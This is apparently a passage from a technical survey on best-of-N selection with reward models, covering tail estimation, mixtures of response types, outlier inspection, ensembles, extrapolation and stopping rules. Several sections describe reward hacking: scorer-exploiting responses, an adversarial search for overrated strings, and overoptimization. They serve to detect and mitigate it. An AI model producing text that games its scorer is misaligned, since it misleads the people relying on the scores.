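Applying an increasing function to the scores doesn't change the best-of-N choice, but it can turn a light tail into a heavy one or give the scores an upper limit. Suppose the raw scores follow an exponential distribution with rate 1. We can leave them as they are, take their exponential, or apply the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps every score to between 0 and 1.

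| Scale | Score that 1% exceed | Score that 0.1% exceed | Score that 0.01% exceed | Shape ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score s | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 0 |
| Exponential e^s | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−s)) | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | −1 |

Each column refers to the same responses. On the exponential scale, their scores follow a Pareto distribution, because P(e^S > x) = P(S > log x) = 1/x. On the sigmoid scale, they bunch up near their upper limit of 1. The language model, the prompt and the ranking are the same in all three rows, so whether the tail is heavy depends on the score scale as well as the model.

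Zhou's study shows the effect on real toxicity scores. Detoxify computes an unbounded number and passes it through a sigmoid to get a probability. Fits to the top 5% of these probabilities gave ξ between 0.91 and 1.21 for four language models, which would indicate a very heavy tail. But a probability cannot exceed 1, and the goodness-of-fit test rejected three of the four fits. Undoing the sigmoid and refitting the top 1% gave ξ between −0.18 and 0.00, and all four fits passed the test.

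Zhou attributes the false heavy tail to the ceiling at 1. The sigmoid's shape at low values is probably another cause. Most of the completions had toxicity probabilities well below 1%, where a sigmoid is almost the same as an exponential, and taking the exponential of a score with an exponential tail produces a Pareto tail. The higher threshold in the second fit may also account for some of the change.

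The scale of the scores matters when a method uses their size, as training to raise the average score does. Kwa and colleagues point out that rescaling can make a heavy-tailed reward light-tailed, but may discard real information. If a stock-trading agent's reward is clipped to a fixed range, for example, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward. Whether rescaling is harmless therefore depends on what the score is meant to measure, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

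### Two meanings of "heavy tail"

Hsu and colleagues divide the scores by a maximum possible value, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and study the gap below the top, G = 1 − score. They assume that

P(G ≤ g) ≈ g^(1/κ),

and call the tail heavy when κ (kappa) is large. With κ = 0.1, only one response in 100 scores above 0.37. With κ = 1, the scores are uniform, and with κ = 10, half of all responses score within 0.001 of the maximum.

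In the classical sense, a heavy tail means that a few responses score far above the rest, which cannot happen on a scale that ends at 1. The two meanings are connected through 1/G, which follows a Pareto distribution with shape κ, so Hsu and colleagues can apply the Hill estimator to it. The scores themselves then have a classical shape of ξ = −κ, so a larger κ puts them further from a classical heavy tail.

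In a pool with a classical heavy tail, the highest score keeps rising quickly as N grows, but with a large κ the first few samples already score close to the maximum, so further samples add little. Hsu and colleagues select more cautiously when κ is larger, so someone who read "heavy-tailed" in the classical sense would apply the caution to the wrong prompts. Hsu and colleagues invite this confusion by writing that heavy tails leave substantial headroom for exploration, although under their formula the average score is κ/(1 + κ), or 0.91 for κ = 10.

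The estimate also depends on the assumed maximum score. For the eight scores in the earlier example, the Hill estimate from their gaps below the maximum would be 0.55 if the maximum were 10 and 0.15 if it were 20. Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural maximum, so someone has to choose one.

Across 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each, Hsu and colleagues found that κ varied widely, from what they define as light tails to heavy ones. Under their rule for choosing k, each estimate used the top 32 scores and had a standard error of about 18% of its value, so sampling noise probably explains only a small part of the variation. They warn that the estimate can be very noisy with fewer than 50 samples. With 50, the same rule uses only the top seven scores, and the standard error is 38%.

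They also warn that several peaks in the score distribution can distort the estimate. If ten of the top 32 responses belong to a high-scoring group and the other 22 to a lower one, the estimate mostly reflects the distance between the groups.

Other papers define heavy tails differently. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) rates the severity of errors made by 21 language models on a scale with eight positive levels. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than an exponential over those levels. The distributions for 17 of the models met this definition, but a power law was not the best fit for any of them.

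### Tail checks on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues made an early check in 2024 on two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They tested the Pythia model only on random token strings, and its scores were approximately normal. For Starling's scores of random strings, the Hill estimates were about 0.20 over part of the range and fluctuated elsewhere. That value is weak evidence of a heavy tail, since normal scores can produce it too. For Starling's scores of texts from Llama 7B-chat, the Hill plot did not stabilize, and a plot against exponential quantiles bent downwards, as it does for a light tail. They concluded that Starling was probably light-tailed on realistic text. Zhou notes that they did not fit a generalized Pareto distribution.

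Later measurements with newer reward models gave similar results. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* sampled 5,000 completions of each of two partial answers to a competition problem. In the upper tail, the log density of the Skywork-Reward-V2 scores followed a downward parabola, as it would for a normal distribution.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* is broader, with six reward models and 10,000 responses per problem. It compares the lengths of the right and left tails, separately for correct and incorrect answers, in three combinations of dataset and language model. The right tail was shorter in 26 of the 36 cases and never more than 1.6 times as long as the left. Many of the exceptions involved incorrect answers from Pythia-12B, a weak model on these problems.

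The same study tested which distributions fit the scores for Pythia-12B. For incorrect answers scored by the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Qwen3, a normal distribution passed the test on 9% of problems. Student's t, which is symmetric but has heavy tails, also passed on 9%, while a skewed normal distribution passed on 41%. Asymmetry therefore explained much more of the misfit than heavy tails did. However, these tests cover the whole distribution, so a few unusual scores at the very top would hardly affect them.

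Sampling can also miss rare, very high scores. If one response in 100,000 triggered a fault in the scorer and received a score of 50, a pool of 10,000 would probably contain no such response, and all three estimators could indicate a light tail. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for token strings that Starling scores highly, using a method designed to find adversarial prompts. The best string they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary Llama responses, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1,340). The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so it does not rule out higher scores.

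## Separating groups of responses and inspecting outliers

Every tail estimate treats the top scores as draws from one smooth distribution. That is a poor description if some responses refuse the request while others answer it, or if the highest-scoring response is garbled. Only reading the responses can show whether either problem is present, but the scores help in choosing which ones to read.

### Pools that mix several kinds of response

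A language model often gives distinct kinds of response to one prompt. It may solve a problem or make a particular mistake, refuse a request or comply, finish its answer or run into the length limit. If kind k makes up a share w_k of the responses and its scores have density f_k, the density of the whole pool is the mixture

f(s) = Σ w_k · f_k(s).

The variance splits into a part within the groups and a part between them:

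Var(S) = Σ w_k · σ_k² + Σ w_k · (μ_k − μ)²,

where μ_k and σ_k² are the mean and variance of group k and μ is the mean of the whole pool.

Suppose a model complies with a borderline request 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time. Scores are normally distributed within each group, with a mean of 4 for compliant responses, a mean of −2 for refusals, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. The mean of the pool is 1.6, but only about three responses in 2,000 score within one point of it. The variance is 0.25 within the groups and 8.64 between them, so 97% of the total comes from the difference between complying and refusing. The pool's standard deviation of 3.0 is therefore a poor measure of how much the compliant responses differ from each other.

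### Groups without separate peaks

The scores of two groups can overlap so much that the histogram has a single peak. If the groups are the same size and their scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, two peaks appear only when the means are more than two standard deviations apart. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) models the scores for a prompt as one level for bad responses and a higher level for good ones, plus normal noise. It measures separation by ρ, the gap between the levels divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Under this model, a random good response outscores a random bad one with probability Φ(ρ/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is 76% for ρ = 1 and 92% for ρ = 2. A reward model can therefore distinguish good from bad responses fairly well even if the histogram has only one peak.

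*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* also gives the mean and variance of the scores for correct and incorrect answers. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18 combinations of scorer and data, by 0.6 to 1.8 standard deviations. The gaps were generally largest on grade-school mathematics, where *Sample, Don't Search* found its two peaks. If the published variances include differences between problems, the gap on a single problem is larger than these figures.

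On 11% of the problems, the mean score of incorrect answers equaled or exceeded that of correct answers. Labeling the higher-scoring group "correct" without checking any answers would therefore be wrong about that often. The study's stopping rule relies on this assumption, so it is open to the same error.

The two peaks on mathematics problems could reflect correctness or an effect of Bradley–Terry training. If correct answers alone still form two peaks, correctness cannot be the whole explanation. For correct answers from Pythia-12B under the reward model RAMO, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test on 47% of problems and a single skewed normal on 74%. A single skewed distribution therefore often fits the correct answers, which favours correctness as the explanation. But Pythia-12B is a weak model and may have produced too few correct answers for the tests to detect a second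 peak.

### Testing for several groups

The dip test (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) is a good first step. It measures the largest vertical distance between the pool's cumulative distribution and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. The p-value is the chance that a uniform sample of the same size gives a distance at least as large. If the pool consists of two single-peaked groups, the distance is at most half the smaller group's share of the pool. In a pool of 1,000 responses, the distance must reach about 0.015 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test usually misses groups that make up less than 3% of the pool, however far their scores are from the rest. Rounded scores can cause false positives, but adding random noise smaller than a rounding step prevents this.

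The next step is to fit mixtures of one, two and three normal distributions. Software searches for the shares, means and standard deviations that make the observed scores most probable. Since an extra component never makes the best fit worse, the usual comparison is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = p · log m − 2 · log L,

where L is the highest likelihood found and p is the number of fitted parameters, which is 2, 5 or 8. The mixture with the lowest BIC is the best compromise between fit and complexity. With 1,000 responses, an extra component has to raise log L by more than 10.4 to lower the BIC. The search should start from several random points and enforce a minimum standard deviation, because a component that shrinks onto a single score can raise the likelihood without limit.

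The last step is to read responses from each group. A response with score s belongs to group k with probability w_k · f_k(s) / f(s). One can draw 20 responses per group from those with a probability above 90%, shuffle them, hide the scores and label each response by kind. If all 20 from one group are refusals, other kinds could still make up to 14% of that group (at 95% confidence). Recorded features such as length, final answer and whether the response reached the token limit then help label the rest of the pool.

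### Skew, small groups and heavy tails

The number of normal components favored by the BIC need not match the number of kinds of response. The least skewed of the four pools of Aouad and colleagues had a skewness of −0.22. With mild skew, fitting a single normal distribution loses roughly the squared skewness divided by 12 in log-likelihood per response, or 0.004 here. Over 8,192 responses the loss adds up to 33, and a second component needs to improve the log-likelihood by only 13.5 for the BIC to favor it. Over 1,000 responses the loss is 4, less than the 10.4 needed. The BIC would therefore probably favor two components in the large pool and one in the small pool, although both come from the same distribution. Including a single skewed normal distribution in the comparison helps to avoid this mistake.

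A small second group can also look like a heavy tail. Suppose 99% of the scores are standard normal and 1% are normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. Both groups have light tails, but the survival function flattens, falling only from 1.1% at t = 3 to 0.5% at t = 5.

| Scores used | ξ for a standard normal | ξ with the 1% group added |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | −0.13 | 0.20 |
| Top 0.5% | about −0.08 | −0.38 |

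Matching the mean and variance of the excesses over the top-5% threshold gives ξ = 0.20, which would indicate a heavy tail. At the top 0.5%, nearly all the scores come from the small group, and the estimate falls to −0.38, whereas a power law would give similar values at both thresholds. But in a pool of 1,000, only five responses are in the top 0.5%, so reading the ten highest-scoring responses to see whether they have something in common is quicker.

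A group of responses can produce most of the extreme scores without forming its own peak in the histogram. *Sample, Don't Search* notes that in a mixture of two normal distributions, the one with the larger variance dominates the far tail. If 5% of the scores have a standard deviation of 3 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1, all around the same mean, the histogram has one peak, but 99% of the responses that score more than four points above the mean come from that 5%.

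### Disagreement about a single response

Several peaks can also appear in the scores of one response. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) introduces a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores instead of a single number. For one response, 100 draws from this distribution fell into several well-separated regions, which the paper attributes to differing human preferences. ArmoRM returned the same score every time, and DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a reward model that writes out its verdict, gave one narrow peak. This single example does not show how often such disagreement occurs.

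These peaks reflect different opinions of the same text, whereas peaks in a pool usually reflect different texts. A deterministic reward model gives each response only one score, so any spread in its pool comes from differences between responses. A randomized judge adds spread of its own. Scoring a few responses 20 times each separates the two sources. If the scores for a single response form both peaks, the peaks come at least partly from the judge.

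### Reading the highest and lowest responses

The twenty highest-scoring and twenty lowest-scoring responses are worth reading even if the histogram looks unremarkable. Most outliers fall into one of six kinds.

| Kind of outlier | Typical signs | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional work | Correct and unusually complete or original | Answer checker or expert |
| Text that exploits the scorer | Polished steps and a confident tone, but wrong or unhelpful content | Blind comparison with a middling response |
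| Repetition | The same phrase or token many times | Remove the repeats and rescore |
| Language switch | Part of the answer in another language | Translate and rescore |
| Truncation | Ends in mid-sentence | Record of the token limit |
| Scoring bug | Ordinary text with an absurd score | Rescore it alone and inspect the exact input |

Responses that exploit a reward model can be hard to recognize. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives the example of a grade-school problem in which Mandy borrows $100 for three months at 2% interest per month. One high-scoring response treats the 2% as a yearly rate, converts three months to 0.25 years, miscalculates 100 × 0.02 × 0.25 as 5 and answers $105. A low-scoring response gives the correct answer, $106. The wrong response states a formula, defines its terms and works through the steps, so a hurried reader might accept it.

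Invented or irrelevant details are another common sign. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, selected the best of 12,500 answers to a request for the airport closest to Seattle. A single reward model's top-ranked answer named the right airport but also mentioned a direct flight from San Francisco, which was irrelevant to the request.

Low outliers matter when studying failures but not when looking for the best response. Wan and colleagues' filter replaces any score below the predicted 1% quantile with the current mean, which would remove the responses of interest in a study of failures.

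### Tracing an outlier to its source

A score depends on the language model, the prompt and the scorer, so tracing an outlier means changing one of them at a time.

Rescoring the same responses with a second reward model helps check the first for errors. The highest-scoring responses will usually be less extreme under the second model, because their first scores were partly luck. If the two sets of scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7, a response four standard deviations above the mean under the first model will on average be 2.8 above it under the second. A response that scores only at the mean under the second model falls short of that prediction by 3.9 times the standard deviation of scores around it. Such a large shortfall suggests that the first model made an error, but someone still needs to read the response because the second model may have missed something.

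The second reward model should be built on a different pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The resulting 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. For summaries, the medium-sized models averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when one of them was used to select the best of N responses, reward models from other pretraining runs scored that response much lower than those from the same run did. Given the same 16 responses, two models from different runs disagreed on the best one more than half the time. Agreement between two reward models built on the same pretrained model is therefore weak evidence that a response is good.

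Scoring responses from a different language model with the same scorer shows whether the outliers depend on the first model. If the second model rarely produces similar responses but the scorer rates them just as highly, the high scores are due to the scorer and the outliers' frequency is due to the first model. Resampling the prompt shows whether an outlier recurs, but one new pool without it proves little if such responses are rare.

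Editing the responses tests a suspected feature more directly. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs of a better and a worse response and calculates the Bradley–Terry probability that the scorer assigns to the better one. It then recalculates the probability after a change, such as adding typos or using another format or language. The effect size is the average drop in probability divided by the standard deviation of the drops. To get a p-value, the method randomly flips the signs of the drops many times and counts how often the average is at least as large as the original. For example, with 200 pairs, an average drop of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the effect size is 0.2 and the t-statistic is 2.8, so the drop is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The paper tests ten kinds of change and adjusts the results for the number of tests.

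### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble scores every response with several reward models and combines the results. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining k scores: taking their mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of their variance from the mean,

mean(r_1, …, r_k) − λ · variance(r_1, …, r_k).

Suppose five reward models score two responses, and λ = 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
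|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 3.8, 3.7, 3.6, 3.5, 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.59 |

The mean selects A because of a single very high score, while the other two rules select B. A high average with a large variance is also a sign that a response is worth reading.

Taking the lowest or median score across several reward models requires their scores to be on comparable scales. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the result is meaningless if each model adds a different constant to its scores for a prompt. They added a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. If the reward models are already trained, one can instead subtract each model's average score for the pool of responses from its individual scores.

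Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the preferences and judged the results. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement between annotators. With 44-million-parameter reward models choosing the best of up to 12,500 responses, taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance prevented overoptimization. Taking the mean prevented it only when no preferences were reversed. When some were reversed, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single reward model, but this percentage depends on where zero falls on the gold scale. The win rates are easier to interpret. Responses selected by the three kinds of ensemble beat those selected by single reward models about 58% of the time. With 1.3-billion-parameter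 reward models, the mean won 72% of the time and the variance penalty 74%.

Ensembles did not remove invented facts. In the Seattle example, the selected answers put the airport 17.6, 10.7 and 23.7 miles away, depending on how the scores were combined.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles beat single reward models, and that ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds beat those whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed. But overoptimization remained where all members of an ensemble made the same mistake. Language models trained against the ensembles wrote summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for general quality. They also overused formulaic answer formats when rewarded for helpfulness.

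Coste and colleagues may have found more optimistic results because their preferences came from a different source. Their gold model both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so any bias it had counted as true quality. Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgments of summary quality and helpfulness, which can contain biases that every ensemble member learns. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimizing an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the optimum for the biased average. If five reward models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 and all overrate long answers by one point, averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.45 but leaves the overrating at one point.

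### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

The "caution" method of Yu and colleagues needs only one reward model. It measures how unusual a response looks to that model and lowers the score accordingly. The researchers take the reward model's internal state after its tenth layer, T(x, y), for prompt x and response y. They then train a second, lighter network P to predict this state on up to 5,000 ordinary responses from the language model. Training needs no quality labels. The prediction error should be small for familiar responses and large for unfamiliar ones, so the method selects the response with the highest value of

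r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

after putting the reward scores and the errors on a common scale.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, and N up to 512. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard contains other kinds of reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

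| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward score minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, combining the reward score with the penalty was 9.6 percentage points better than using the reward score alone at N = 512. On the other two datasets, selecting the most familiar response without using the reward score worked best. Using the reward score therefore made the results worse on those datasets, and the penalty mainly reduced this effect.

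Part of the gain comes from formatting. The instructions required a particular format for the final answer, and Yu and colleagues note that many responses with the right answer didn't follow it. The penalty tends to filter these out. In one example, a wrong and wrongly formatted response fell from the top of 1,000 responses to 996th place, and in another, a correct and properly formatted response rose from 976th to first. The results may therefore overstate how well the method detects bad reasoning.

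With a penalty weight of 0.8, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 81.0% when P predicted the reward model's internal state, but 74.9% when it predicted the output of a random network. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the prediction error of the lighter ones but led to slightly lower accuracy, probably because they also predicted unusual responses well.

A large error shows only that a response is unfamiliar. A mistake that the language model makes often will look familiar and won't be penalized, and an original, correct solution may be penalized heavily. Someone inspecting outliers can use the error to decide which high-scoring responses to read first, but still has to judge their quality separately.

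## Predicting the gain from best-of-N and choosing N

Researchers can use a pool of scored responses to predict how much the top score will rise as N grows, and when the gain from another sample will be too small to justify the compute. These predictions apply only to the score, which can keep rising after true quality has started to fall.

Just as the winner's score rank is below u with probability u^N, the highest of N scores has the distribution

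P(highest score ≤ t) = F(t)^N,

where F(t) is the chance that a single score is at most t. The average of this distribution is the expected maximum. Another sample raises the maximum only if it beats the best response so far, and the best response can only get harder to beat. The expected gain from each new sample therefore never increases with N, as Raman and colleagues prove for any distribution with a finite mean.

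### How fast the top score rises

| Score distribution | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Growth for large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | approaches 1 |
| Standard normal | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 | roughly √(2 log N) |
| Exponential with rate 1 | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 9.8 | log N + 0.58 |
| Pareto with exponent 2 and minimum 1 | 2 | 5.7 | 18 | 56 | 177 | √(πN) |

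Doubling N adds 0.69 points to the expected maximum of exponential scores, however large N already is. For normal scores, going from 100 to 200 samples adds 0.24 standard deviations, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds 0.19. For Pareto scores, doubling N multiplies the expected maximum by about 1.4. A few very high draws raise this expected value well above the result of a typical run. At N = 100, the maximum has a mean of 18 but a median of 12.

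Unlike the gain in score points, the win rate doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. It is the chance that the selected response outscores a single new response from the base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the win rate is at most N/(N + 1). When there are no ties, the win rate equals this limit, which is also the selected response's average score rank. The win rate is therefore 91% at N = 10 and 99% at N = 100 for every distribution in the table.

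### How far selection moves the responses

The KL divergence from the base model, log N − (N − 1)/N, doesn't depend on the tail either. At N = 1,000 it is 5.9 nats, while the expected score rises by 3.2 points for the normal distribution, 6.5 for the exponential and 54 for the Pareto. Because the divergence grows only logarithmically with N, reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* points out.

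Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. It assumes that scores never tie, but identical responses always get the same score. Suppose a model gives one of two responses, each with probability 1/2. At most, best-of-N returns the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at N = 64 and keeps growing with N.

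If no single response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. At N = 64 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is 0.008 nats, so the formula works well for long, varied responses. It is loose when the model is likely to produce the highest-scoring response many times among the N samples. If that response has probability ε, the true divergence levels off at log(1/ε) as N grows. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at N = 20 with Gemma 9B.

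Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate that uses the base model's probability ε for the response that best-of-N selected:

(1 − ε)^N · [log N + (N − 1) · log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N] + (1 − (1 − ε)^N) · log[(1 − (1 − ε)^N)/ε].

This estimate never exceeds the simple formula and is close to it when ε is very small. In their numerical examples, it closely followed the true divergence on average, although single estimates can vary a lot when a rare response scores highest.

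### Estimating the curve from one pool

*WebGPT* (2021), which describes a system that answers questions by browsing the web, estimates the expected maximum from one pool of m responses by averaging the maximum over every possible subset of N responses. Running best-of-N many times and averaging the results also gives an estimate, but the paper calls this very wasteful because every run uses N new responses and the runs for one N are not reused for another.

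This doesn't require listing the subsets. Sort the pool from the lowest score to the highest. The response at position j is the best of a subset only if the other N − 1 members come from the j − 1 responses below it. There are C(j − 1, N − 1) such subsets out of C(m, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is therefore

Σ s_j · C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(m, N),

with s_j the j-th lowest score and the sum running from j = N to m.

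For example, take m = 5 responses with scores 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9. With N = 2 there are ten pairs. The lowest response is never the better of a pair, and the others are the better one in 1, 2, 3 and 4 pairs. The weights are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the estimate is 0.2 + 0.8 + 1.5 + 3.6 = 6.1. The same five scores give the whole curve:

| N | Weights, from lowest to highest score | Estimated expected maximum |
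|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 9.0 |

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the estimator is unbiased. It also cancels factors in the binomial coefficients, which would otherwise be too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. The same weights can be computed by starting with N/m for the top response and multiplying the weight at position j by (j − N)/(j − 1) to get the weight at position j − 1.

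Drawing random subsets from the pool only approximates the exact formula's result. A pool of 1,024 responses has more than 10¹⁰⁰ subsets of size 64, and for exponential scores with rate 1, averaging the top scores of 100 random subsets adds an error of about 0.12 points. The exact formula removes that error, but not the error from the pool itself, which is about 0.3 points in this case. The estimate also becomes less reliable as N approaches the pool size m, because the top response has weight N/m, which is half the total weight at N = m/2. A pool about ten times the largest N of interest is therefore safer.

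### Predicting beyond the pool

The estimator stops at N = m. To predict a larger N, one can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the scores above a threshold t, as for measuring tail weight. If a fraction p of the pool exceeds t, about Np of N new responses will too. When Np is large and ξ is below 1, the expected maximum is approximately

t + (σ/ξ) · [(Np)^ξ · Γ(1 − ξ) − 1],

where Γ is the gamma function. For ξ = 0 this becomes t + σ · (log(Np) + 0.58).

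The fit can predict scores higher than any in the pool, but the prediction depends heavily on ξ. The table shows how far above the threshold the expected maximum lies if the estimate of ξ is exact, or off by its standard error of 0.14. The fit uses the top 5% of a pool of 1,024, the true ξ is zero, and σ is held at 1.

| N | ξ = −0.14 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
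| 10,000 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 11.7 |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 18.8 |

The gap between the outer columns grows from about 3 points to nearly 14. In practice it is somewhat narrower, since fits with a larger ξ tend to have a smaller σ. Around N = 1,000, a fit that badly missed the pool's highest scores would be easy to spot, which limits the error, but at N = 100,000 there is no data to check the fit against.

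The tail may also change shape beyond the highest scores in the pool. If a scorer fault inflates one response in 100,000, a pool of 1,024 will almost certainly contain no such response, but best-of-100,000 will select one 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve of true quality past the pool size for a similar reason. Predicting the score at two or three times the pool size is usually reasonable, but a prediction at 100 times the pool size depends mostly on what is assumed about the tail.

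### Dividing samples among prompts

When many prompts share a fixed total number of samples, giving every prompt the same N is rarely best. Suppose two prompts have exponential scores with scales of 1 and 3 points. The (N + 1)th sample adds an expected 1/(N + 1) points on the first prompt and 3/(N + 1) on the second, so the second should get about three times as many samples. The two expected maxima add up to 20.7 points with 100 samples each, and to 21.3 with 50 for the first prompt and 150 for the second. An equal split would need 114 samples per prompt to reach 21.3.

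In practice the distributions are unknown, so AdaBoN, the allocation method of Raman and colleagues, uses part of its sampling budget to estimate them. In the main experiments, each batch had five prompts and a budget of 600 responses. The method first samples 90 responses to every prompt and fits a kernel density estimate to each set of scores. It then simulates how much different numbers of further samples would raise each prompt's best score, and assigns the remaining 150 samples one at a time to the prompt with the largest expected gain. Because each further sample for a prompt adds less expected gain than the one before, this greedy procedure is optimal if the estimated distributions are right. It needs only two rounds of generation, and the responses within each round can be generated in parallel.

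On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, AdaBoN had a higher total score than an equal split in 54% to 62% of runs on the median batch, depending on the language model and reward model. The advantage generally grew with the number of prompts in the batch. It was smallest for the left-skewed scores that ArmoRM gave to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Left-skewed scores bunch near the top, so extra samples barely raise the best score for any prompt, and an equal split is close to optimal.

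Raman and colleagues also report that AdaBoN competes with equal splits that have a 20% larger budget, which probably overstates the saving. They sum, over budgets from 1 to 240 samples per prompt, the probability that AdaBoN does at least as well as an equal split with that budget. With 120 samples per prompt, AdaBoN's median results were 148 to 154. But on a single prompt, plain best-of-120 would get about 130 on this measure, so 120 is too low a baseline.

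A simpler method that divided the remaining 150 samples in proportion to each prompt's standard deviation did no better than an equal split, winning 48% to 50% of the time. One likely reason is that the standard deviation includes the spread of low scores, which doesn't affect the maximum. It also ignores how good the best response already is, and a prompt with widely spread scores may have little left to gain if the first round happened to produce a very good response. The expected improvement over the current best is therefore a better guide than the spread alone.

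Adding up scores across prompts also treats a one-point gain as equally valuable on every prompt, a choice that the scores cannot justify.

### When to stop sampling

If each sample carries a penalty of c score points, the best fixed N is the largest N for which the Nth sample raises the expected maximum by at least c. For exponential scores with rate 1 and c = 0.01, that is N = 100. The expected maximum is then 5.19, and subtracting the total penalty of 1 point leaves 4.19.

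Stopping as soon as a good response appears does better. Economists know this as the Pandora's box problem, in which someone pays to open boxes with random prizes and keeps the best one. When the score distribution is known, the optimal rule is to stop once a score reaches the threshold τ at which the expected excess of a new score over τ equals the cost:

E[max(S − τ, 0)] = c.

In the example, τ = log(1/c) = 4.61. Each response has a 1% chance of reaching it, so the rule again takes 100 samples on average, but the expected final score is 5.61 instead of 5.19. Some runs stop after a few samples, which leaves more samples for runs whose first 100 responses are poor.

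The higher score comes with a larger shift away from the base model. Beirami and colleagues calculate that a rule accepting the first response in the top fraction w has a KL divergence of log(1/w) and a win rate of 1 − w/2. For w = 0.01 these are 4.61 nats and 99.5%, compared with 3.62 nats and 99.0% for best-of-100. Threshold rules are therefore more attractive than best-of-N when saving compute matters more than staying close to the base model.

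Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, extend the threshold rule to unknown distributions. Their method fits a tail to the scores above the median and uses it to estimate the 99% quantile, κ. It then converts a score v into an "acceptance rate",

min(1, 2e^v / (e^v + e^κ)),

so that one cost can apply to prompts with different score scales. A response at the 99% quantile has a rate of 1, and one that scores a point lower has a rate of 0.54. After every new sample the method refits the tail and stops if the best response has reached an upper estimate of the threshold. Using an upper estimate makes it less likely to stop too early while the tail is still uncertain.

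The method fits an exponential distribution to the tail of e^v, which makes the fitted tail of v lighter than a normal distribution's. If the real tail is heavier than the fitted one, the method may underestimate the gain from further samples.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, sampling 960 responses for each combination and shuffling their order 100 times. They compared it with best-of-N, using the fixed N that reached the same average acceptance rate on each prompt. For target rates of 0.75 or more, the method needed 15% to 35% fewer samples, with the largest reductions at the highest targets. When both methods used the same number of samples on average, it found the higher score more than 54% of the time in most of the cost settings.

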